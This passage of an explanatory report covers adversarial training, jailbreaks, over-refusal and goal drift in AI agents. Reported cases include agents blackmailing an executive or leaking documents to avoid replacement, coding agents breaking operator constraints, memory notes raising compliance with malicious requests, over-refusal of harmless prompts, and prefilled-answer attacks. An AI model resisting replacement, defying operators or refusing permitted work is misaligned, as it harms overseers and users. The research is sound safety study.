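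A test can also select the wrong model. In another experiment on UNSW-NB15 without drift, installing the new model only if it scored higher than the current one raised balanced accuracy by 0.51 points compared with always installing it. But the share of attacks detected fell by about 1 point, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so the higher-scoring model could be a poorer fit for the policy of a hospital that considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm.

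Finding attacks for the test is also difficult. If 1% of connections are attacks, a random sample of 32 has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of containing none, and then it can't be used to check whether the new model still detects them. More demanding tests can reject too many useful updates. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried one that required strong statistical evidence before each replacement. In five replays of CICIDS2017, it rejected nearly every update and so kept at most 9% of the improvement from always installing the new model.

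Stored examples can also preserve an outdated goal. When the hospital bans staff from opening records on their own phones, its archive still contains thousands of such connections labeled "harmless". A test based on that archive would favor a detector that ignores the ban over one that enforces it. Somebody who knows about the ban has to relabel the archive before the hospital can use the test again.

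## What adversarial training changes besides robustness

An intrusion detector that retrains on new traffic learns about an attack only after it has begun. In adversarial training, engineers instead attack a model before deploying it and train it on the inputs that make it fail. They can then compare it with a copy trained on the same data without attacks.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. If *x* is an input, *y* its correct label and L the loss, it solves

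min over θ of E[L(*x*, *y*; θ)]

where E is the average over examples. Adversarial training lets an adversary add a change δ to each input before the model receives it, and solves

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)]

where Δ is the set of permitted changes. Suppose one setting of a detector's parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on unchanged traffic and 5 on traffic that an adversary has altered as harmfully as Δ permits, while another setting gives 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training prefers the first setting and adversarial training the second.

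*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure for adversarial training. For each training example, a program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example, and the two steps repeat. The searches slow training, and the model may also need more examples.

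Someone has to choose Δ. For images, researchers often let the adversary change each pixel's brightness by up to a small amount ε, such as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the hospital's traffic, Δ might include changes to the size and timing of messages but not to their destination. An attacker who finds a change outside Δ may still fool the model. Adversarial training against a fixed Δ is therefore not open-ended adaptation, although engineers can widen Δ and retrain the model when new attacks appear.

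### A theorem about accuracy and robustness

A model's *standard accuracy* is the share of unchanged inputs it classifies correctly, and its *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs it classifies correctly whatever permitted change the adversary makes. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that for some tasks no model can score highly on both. Adversarial training therefore cannot make both high on those tasks, even though it gives the model extra and unusually hard examples.

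In the hospital example, their task becomes labeling connections as attacks or harmless, with half of them attacks. One strong clue, perhaps a connection's destination, points to the right label with probability *p*, which is 0.95 in their main example. There are also many weak clues, such as small differences in timing. Each is a number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +η for attacks and −η for harmless connections, where η is tiny.

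Together, the weak clues are better than the strong one. With 10,000 of them and η at 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A detector using only this average would be right about 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can shift every weak clue by 2η, or 0.06, can move the expected value equally far to the wrong side, making the detector wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

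The theorem covers every possible detector for this task. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − *d*, its robust accuracy against this adversary is at most

*d* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.95, a detector with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy, and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. A detector can reach that last limit by using only the strong clue.

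To see why, suppose a detector makes at most 10 mistakes on 1,000 connections. The strong clue is wrong for 50 of them, so the detector can follow it in at most 10 of those 50 cases, or 20%. Now suppose an adversary shifts the weak clues so that they always point the wrong way. For 950 connections, the strong clue is still right and conflicts with the weak ones. These connections look the same to the detector as the earlier conflicts, so it again follows the strong clue at most 20% of the time and gets at most 190 right. For the other 50, every clue is wrong. A detector that went against all its clues would get these right, but it would make far more mistakes on ordinary traffic.

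More data would not help, because even a detector with the exact probabilities would face the same choice. Training determines which option it takes. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a standard type of linear classifier has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training, and 95% on both after adversarial training.

### Whether real images force the choice

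Researchers had already seen standard accuracy fall when they trained image classifiers adversarially. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on four public datasets: one of handwritten digits, one of house numbers, and two of photographs of animals and objects.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: standard accuracy | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
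|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 86.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 2.7% | 91.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% | 7.9% | 90.3% | 82.3% |

The robust accuracy figures are upper limits because they come from one method of attack, and a stronger attack might lower them. Adversarial training barely lowered standard accuracy on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it lowered standard accuracy by 10 points, and the classifier still got more than half of the attacked images wrong.

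Yang and colleagues deny that such losses are inevitable. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training data, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, while the attacks change pixels by at most 0.031. After they removed a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of the four datasets, the smallest distance in every dataset was at least three times the size of the attack.

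A classifier can then be both accurate and robust. Suppose images with different labels are always at least 2*r* apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attack that moves a cat picture by less than *r* leaves it less than *r* from a cat and more than *r* from any dog, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to such data, because the two classes in their task overlap.

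However, this argument assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, and a real one learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on new ones. It had enough capacity to fit the attacked examples but did not learn a rule that generalized. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and new images. On the house numbers, one robust method combined with dropout reached 95.2% standard accuracy, close to the 96.7% of ordinary training with dropout. Its robust accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training with dropout.

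Tsipras and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They noted that even if a perfect classifier exists for some set of images, current networks may get part of their accuracy from clues that an adversary can manipulate, and will lose that part when trained to ignore those clues. Both positions can therefore be true of the same dataset.

By the end of 2024, the open question was mostly how to learn robust classifiers that work on new data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) identifies this as the difficulty and stresses how much the amount of training data matters. It also notes that calculating a network's exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, which makes claims to have closed the gap hard to check. The 2025 and 2026 studies of language models discussed below measure the size of the trade-off and try to reduce it, but they do not settle whether it is inherent.

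### Other side effects in image classifiers

A drop in average accuracy may be concentrated in a few classes. If a classifier with ten equally common classes loses 10 points of accuracy overall, it may have lost 10 points on every class, or 50 points on two classes and none on the rest. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, reports that adversarially trained models have uneven accuracy and robustness across classes, and that one attempt to correct this by weighting classes differently in the training loss made overall performance worse. For the hospital, a small average drop in accuracy would be much less acceptable if it fell mainly on night-shift logins.

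Adversarial training also teaches a model to ignore some changes that may matter. The two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so an image halfway between them is 0.106 from each. If Δ permitted changes of 0.125, the model would be trained to give that image both labels. Tsipras and colleagues avoided training with changes this large because they can turn an image into a real example of another class. The hospital would have the same problem if it trained a model to give the same answer whenever the dose in a pump message changed by up to 10%, because the model would overlook a 10% overdose.

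Some side effects of adversarial training are improvements. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised standard accuracy when they had only a few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits. The attacked examples served as additional data, and the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

The networks also came to rely on features that make more sense to people. Tsipras and colleagues calculated which pixels most influenced each network's loss. The results looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. When they changed an image heavily to mislead an adversarially trained network, it began to look like the wrong class to people too, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original. They attribute this to Δ containing only changes that people ignore, so that training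 made the networks ignore them as well. They describe these experiments as exploratory.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword the requests to get around this refusal. A prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request is called a *jailbreak*. Adversarial training for a language model therefore uses reworded harmful requests as its attacked inputs, and lowers the probability that the model complies with them.

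The most noticeable side effect is *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 such harmless prompts, and report the *compliance rate*, the share of these prompts that the model answers.

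Lu and colleagues studied how ordinary safety training, without adversarial attacks, leads models to refuse harmless requests. They trained models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. In a smaller model, the estimated probability of refusing a request to describe a hurricane rose to about 10% for part of training.

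They explain this by how similar prompts are inside the model. When training raises the probability of refusing prompt *x*, the probability of refusing another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to K(*x*′, *x*), which measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout training, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

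Refusal can depend on individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. They also took 20 harmless prompts that one model almost never refused and appended words strongly associated with violence or sex. Refusals rose by 37 points more than when they appended neutral words.

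### Measuring safety, helpfulness and ability together

A study that reported only attack success and exam scores could miss over-refusal completely. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Its method gives one copy of the model a harmful request in plain form and another copy the same request rewritten as an attack. Training pushes the second copy's word probabilities towards the first's at each point in the answer the second copy has begun. The model thus learns to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

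In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, faced several attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and a request counted as a failure if any attack succeeded. The failure rate fell from 100% to 14% after five rounds of training. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.2%. But compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 84% to 31%. The refusal rate rose most for prompts that ask for definitions, from 0% to 92%. It rose from 8% to 68% for prompts that use a word with a second, harmful meaning, and only from 8% to 16% for prompts about public information.

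An earlier method, distributional adversarial training, left the same model with a 44% failure rate and 50% compliance. Greater robustness came with less helpfulness here, and the exam score did not reflect the loss.

The damage can be far worse. Akhondzadeh and colleagues normally include an *anchor*, a second loss that keeps the model's answers to everyday prompts close to what they were. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B for one round, with and without the anchor. The model complied with 75.6% of the harmless prompts with the anchor and none without it. After three rounds of simpler training on fixed refusals, with an anchor, every attack on the training requests failed, but compliance with the harmless prompts was down to 3.6%.

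Not every form of adversarial training has this result. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the result. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites these to look suspicious. The defender loses reward both for refusing a harmless request and for giving a harmful answer.

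Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse through several independent internal mechanisms, so that disabling one would not disable refusal. They also kept the models' answers to harmless prompts, including look-alikes, close to the originals. All three studies tested Qwen2.5-14B:

| Study | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Compliance with harmless prompts, before and after | General ability, before and after |
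|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 100% → 14% | 84% → 31% | 78.9 → 78.2 (MMLU) |
| Liu and colleagues | 17% → 8% | 96% → 96% | 36.9 → 38.1 (instruction following) |
| Coalson and Hong | 29% → 1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4 → 68.0 (average of six tests) |

The rows can't be used as a ranking because the papers tested compliance differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count the best of many attacks on each request, which raises their figures, while Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of adversarial prompts and Coalson and Hong average over six attacks. Even the untrained model's compliance varies from 84% to 96% across the papers. Differences in how the researchers identified refusals may explain part of this variation. Coalson and Hong searched 50 answers for typical refusal phrases, whereas Akhondzadeh and colleagues used all 250 prompts and also counted indirect refusals. After their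 training, Akhondzadeh and colleagues recorded 169 indirect refusals and one flat refusal, and a phrase search might have missed many of the indirect ones.

Results for the same method can differ even more. *Latent adversarial training* attacks a model by altering its internal activity instead of its input. Liu and colleagues report that it cut compliance on Llama-3.1-8B from 92.4% to 0.4%. On the older Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 52.8% compliance after the same kind of training, and Coalson and Hong measured 60%. The size of the side effect evidently depends on details of the model and training as well as the method.

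### Which methods reduce the trade-off

The more successful methods directly train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. Everyday prompts alone protect less against needless refusals, because a model can keep answering questions about hurricanes while refusing every prompt that contains the word "kill". Akhondzadeh and colleagues used only everyday conversations in the anchor for Qwen2.5-14B, which may help explain that model's low compliance. But their anchor for Llama-3-8B included look-alikes, and compliance still fell from 80% to 44%.

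Coalson and Hong varied how much weight training gave to harmless prompts. In a small model from Google, with a weight of zero, 0.1% of attacks succeeded and compliance was 40.8%. With the highest weight they tried, 1.8% of attacks succeeded and compliance was 94.5%. The trade-off remained, but a small loss of robustness came with a large gain in helpfulness. Their XSTest results warrant some caution because they trained on 200 of its prompts and tested on the other 50.

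In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, small errors in the reasoning could grow. For example, a model might begin to answer a harmless question, raise an unnecessary doubt, and end up refusing. The researchers therefore trained models on 1,000 examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. In 800, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful answer and then stops. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request and then corrects itself.

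With this training, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 26% to 9%. The model refused 18% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 16.8% before training, compared with 25% to 66% under four rival methods. Scores changed little on two mathematics tests and one coding test. Increasing the share of the first kind of example made the model more robust, while increasing the share of the second made it refuse less. The training is adversarial in a looser sense, since Zhu and colleagues wrote the flawed reasoning into the examples in advance and did not search for the worst case during training.

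Lu and colleagues instead added a training stage before safety training to push apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised compliance on OR-Bench, a separate set of look-alikes, from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts went from 95% to 94%. Adding the look-alikes to the safety training instead raised compliance only to 53%. However, the method's answers were rated better by a judging model than those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only 45.8% of comparisons. The study used ordinary safety training, so it does not show how the separation would hold up under attack.

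Self-play comes closest to open-ended adaptation, because the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses as the defender improves. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Liu and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the game in its simplest form. Suppose the judge gives a bare refusal a reward of 0 and a harmful answer a negative reward. If neither player can do better by changing its own strategy, every answer by the defender has a reward of at least 0. Otherwise the attacker would use the prompt that produced a negative reward, and the defender would do better to refuse it. A model that refused everything would also meet this guarantee, which is why they added the penalty for refusing harmless requests. The guarantee also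 covers only what the judge considers harmful. In practice, training stops well before neither player can improve, and an attack system that plans over several turns still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-14B 66% of the time, compared with 76% before training.

Without additional training on the model's earlier answers, the game also lowered the model's score for following ordinary instructions from 36.9 to 21.0, even though the model refused few harmless requests. The game's own scores did not measure this side effect. The additional training restored the instruction-following score but left the defences somewhat weaker.

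### Weaknesses that ordinary tests miss

Training can also hide a fault without removing it. After distributional adversarial training, Qwen2.5-14B gave the same response to plain harmful requests in 99.7% of 100,000 samples. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Its direct refusals disappeared within eight tokens (words or parts of words). The model mostly produced broken text instead, and occasionally complied. Their own method preserved a substantial share of refusals in the same test. Distributional adversarial training had mainly taught the model how to begin a response, and a test in which the model wrote the whole response to an ordinary prompt would not have revealed this.

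### Whether altered behaviour shows an altered goal

In adversarial training, the designers replace the objective, and some of the resulting changes are what the new objective rewards. For example, the detector in the theorem loses 4 points of standard accuracy because its training now counts only the worst case.

Whether the hospital should want this depends on how often attackers alter its traffic. Suppose they alter a share *a* of all connections, and the hospital counts every mistake equally. The adversarially trained detector is right 95% of the time, whatever *a* is. The ordinary one is right on 99% of unaltered connections and at most 19% of altered ones, or at most 99 − 80*a* percent overall. The ordinary detector is therefore worse if *a* is above 5%. If *a* is below 4%, it is better even if every attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues also point out that most systems rarely meet adversarial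 inputs, and that their designers may be unwilling to lose accuracy on other inputs.

If attacks are common, trading some standard accuracy for robustness serves the hospital's goal and is not erosion. If attacks are rare, the new training objective is a poor proxy for that goal, and the detector serves the hospital less well even though it has learned exactly what its training rewarded. The detector has no goal of its own in either case, so its drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence about whether agents lose theirs.

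Over-refusal is a clearer failure, because the designers wanted a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. If the training signal covers only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Llama-3-8B's zero compliance after training without an anchor is an almost pure example of premise 4 in the argument for necessary erosion, that changes last because they work against threats. But the result depends on the signal, since the same training with an anchor preserved most of the model's helpfulness in that round. The models in these studies changed because designers trained them to resist attacks, unlike agents that lose safety behaviour through self-improvement.

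It is less clear whether the models acquired a new goal, such as avoiding any request that sounds dangerous, or became worse at recognising harmless ones. The word replacements suggest that recognition is at least part of the problem. If a model objected to what a request asked for, a synonym should make little difference, yet replacing one word changed the refusal rate by up to 28 points. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that their trained model would call stopping a Python process inappropriate and then give the commands for it, which a settled goal of withholding the information would not explain.

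To tell whether a model has lost skill or changed its goal, researchers would have to explain to it why a request is harmless and let it choose between finished answers. None of these experiments did this, so they show that adversarial training can make a model serve its designers' goal less well, but not that it gave the model a different goal.

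## Goal drift in language-model agents

The models trained to resist jailbreaks behaved differently because engineers had changed their parameters. A language-model agent can also depart from its goal while its parameters stay the same. Such an agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. At each step it reads its *context*, which contains its instructions and a record of what it has done and seen so far, and then produces its next action. The context begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent.

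During a long task, the record of the task grows, and the agent may come to follow it more than the system prompt. The change disappears when the next task starts with an empty record, so it does not last long enough to count as adaptation. An agent that saves notes about each task and rereads them can carry a change into later tasks even though the model stays the same. Retraining changes the model itself. An operator can clear a record or delete a note, but has no comparably simple way to remove something a model learned in training.

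### Drift under pressure in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each stock suited only one of these goals. Every three simulated months, the agent saw new prices and decided what to buy and sell.

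To measure drift, they compared each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent away from its goal. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, then

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(under pressure)

or 0 if the result is negative. In their own example, an agent invests 80% of its money in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, so its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1. Subtracting the baseline means that an agent that always picks stocks badly does not count as drifting.

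Over 30 steps, the agents received emails and news articles that put pressure on their goals. An email to an agent with the emissions goal might argue that pension funds needed higher returns, but no message told the agent to change its goal. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted more from the profit goal than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini did. The drift nearly disappeared when a few added sentences called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told the agent to ignore the alternative.

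That wording was not enough in a harder test, in which the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund had reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapses were small failures to sell stocks it had bought earlier. The other models also had more trouble selling old stocks than buying the right new ones.

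To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking record with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies, as if the agent were copying whatever pattern it found in the record. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also warn that the simulation is too simple to rank stronger models and covers only goals stated in a prompt. The study therefore has little bearing on whether an agent would lose a goal it learned in training.

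### Continuing a weaker agent's record

In another of these tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a record that GPT-4o mini had begun and bought the wrong stocks for the first time. *Inherited Goal Drift* followed this up in March 2026 with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. GPT-4o mini was the older comparison.

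The researchers measured the state of the fund at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5(A − M)/T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that corrects its course can return to 0 on this measure, whereas the 2025 measure keeps counting earlier mistakes.

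Under 30 steps of direct pressure, every newer model kept a drift score at or very near 0. The researchers then had each model take over for 10 steps from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. When the inherited record contained a 32-step temporary goal followed by 10 steps of GPT-4o mini's drift, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to 0 within 10 steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

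Some of this drift was probably a misreading of the goal. GPT-5 mini drifted after taking over the fund when the system prompt did not say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but not when the prompt said so. If its goal had changed, clearer wording would have given it no reason to sell the old stocks.

An agent's tendency to continue its record can also preserve a goal that the operator has withdrawn. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. So an agent may keep its goal for a long time only because its record is full of examples of pursuing it.

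Obeying the system prompt over other instructions did not reliably protect against drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, but it was among the worst at recovering from an inherited record.

Agents drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones under pressure from messages and deaths in the queue to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Each set-up had just five runs, and the task was simpler than trading. Drift scores also measure how closely an agent follows its instructions, whether or not those instructions are good. This makes the task an odd test of good conduct, because an agent that began to treat the sickest patients first would score badly.

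A single score also doesn't show what went wrong. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the intention is missing from later contexts, from *binding drift*, in which the intention is still there but the model loses track of what it refers to. The hospital's agent would show commitment drift if the rule about the emergency department had dropped out of its context, and binding drift if it could still recite the rule but did not connect it with the machine it was about to disconnect. Repeating the rule might fix commitment drift but not binding drift. Both are hard to catch in time because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, drift builds up from actions that each look plausible.

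### Coding agents that favoured security and privacy

The pressure in the trading simulation worked best when it appealed to values the models had learned in training, such as helpfulness or avoiding harm. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such values make agents more likely to abandon some instructions than others. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks, with a constraint in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. For example, one constraint told the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and its opposite forbade this for security. The other pairs set the usefulness of data against privacy, and speed against security.

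In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the constraint, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a warning that auditors had found a serious violation. Saebo and colleagues ran each combination ten times and checked the code automatically for violations.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were more likely to break constraints that opposed security or privacy than constraints that protected them, though not in every pair. When GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed and was surrounded by comments about security, it was breaking the constraint in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the same constraint. When GPT-5 mini was told to keep personal data intact for analysis, it never broke the constraint without comments, but did so in nearly every run with them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records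 without anonymising them.

GPT-5 mini's rate of deliberate violations of the speed constraint started at 0% and rose as the tasks went on. If the agents had kept their goals throughout and simply ranked security above the operator's instruction, it should have broken the constraint from the start. A fixed ranking could still account for the rise if the comments gave the agent new information. An agent that reads about a failed audit may reasonably infer that its operator would now want an exception, and so change its plan without changing its goal. Saebo and colleagues did not test whether the agent would go back to obeying if told that the comments were forged, which would help to decide between these explanations.

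The answer also depends on whose goal is in question. From the operator's point of view, the agent kept its commitment to the constraint less and less, which is erosion unless the operator would have accepted the comments as a good reason. From the point of view of a developer who had trained the agent to put security first, the agent had put a higher commitment ahead of a lower one. The hospital would have reason to worry in either case, because its rule against cutting off the emergency department conflicts with security during an attack, and an intruder who could write to the agent's files could invent a security reason for breaking the rule.

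The study was limited to small codebases, artificially binary choices, and pairs of values that all involved privacy or security. Some violations without any comments may have been mistakes, because a second check for deliberate violations did not find them. The tasks also took place in one continuous session, so the agents might have complied again in a new one.

### Notes from earlier tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied changes that carry over to later sessions. One of their agents, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the summaries in its context. Without them, it refused about 159 requests (99.4%) and produced working malicious code for 1. With them,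 it refused about 87 (54.4%), produced working malicious code for 33, and neither refused nor succeeded on the other 40.

This agent was adapting to ordinary programming tasks. Nobody had attacked it or shown it harmful examples, so the experiment does not show what adapting to adversaries would have done. An agent that had learned from attacks might have become more suspicious. But the result fits premise 4 of the argument for necessary erosion, that changes last for reasons other than the goal, because the summaries recorded what helped the agent finish its tasks.

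In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in seven models. The agents saved notes while carrying out harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes, and then received harmful requests. To check whether the notes' content mattered or only their length, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that five of the models carried out.

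| Model | Before | With notes | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes caused most of the change. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. The more notes an agent retrieved, the more often it complied with harmful requests. No model returned to its starting level as the tasks continued.

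This kind of change can also be sudden. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent remembered past conversations and their customer ratings. It behaved acceptably for about 60 rounds, then began to give unsafe answers. Shortly before, it had refunded a customer who had no good claim, and the customer had rated it highly. The agent learned from this to offer refunds freely. The ratings were a proxy for good service, but one misleading rating was enough to make the agent pursue high ratings instead.

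As a simple remedy, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and to decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level. Zhao and colleagues had more success adding notes of the agent refusing harmful requests, which largely prevented the increase in harmful behaviour. However, the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, a form of over-refusal.

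### Retraining on self-made tasks

Shao and colleagues also tested models whose parameters had changed. In the Absolute Zero method, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters all gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after this training. When the researchers repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually instead of collapsing suddenly as it had in the customer-service agent. A model trained with a different method to operate a computer lost its habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding fraudulent websites.

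Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Deleting a memory fixes the problem more completely. In the tests with customer ratings, no model behaved unsafely without memories.

An agent system can change in this way even if neither its notes nor its model changes. In one experiment, a program searched for the best way to organise several calls to the same model, using scores on programming problems. The best-scoring arrangement generated three answers and merged or chose among them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step favoured detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful. The evaluation had rewarded detail in ordinary code, where it was useful, and had included no requests that the system should refuse.

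These studies measured behaviour, so they cannot establish whether an agent stopped caring about harm or became worse at recognising it. A loss of skill is plausible, since *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents that revise their own workflows, tools, notes or parameters also lose practical abilities they had mastered. Shao and colleagues say that they did not cover every possible side effect and that larger, realistic, interactive tests are still needed.

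### Agents facing replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested how agents respond to threats against themselves. It placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where each ran an email account. In the main version, the agent's goal was to serve American interests. The agent learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rate was 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B, and Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed the executive in that version.

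Other versions of the experiment tested the threat and the goal conflict separately. When the agent faced a replacement with the same goals and had no special instructions, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. When the agent's position was safe but the company had abandoned the agent's goal, every model leaked confidential documents to a rival at least some of the time. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leak occurred.

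This is almost the opposite of drift, because agents that had been given a goal kept it and dropped other commitments, such as honesty and obedience to the company. It resembles the goal protection that Omohundro predicted, except in the version where the replacement shared the agent's goals. In that version, Claude Opus 4 did not need to resist replacement to protect its goal. Some models wrote that they distrusted the claim about shared goals, and others only asserted that self-preservation mattered. The agents responded to a threat but did not adapt to it, because nothing in them had lastingly changed.

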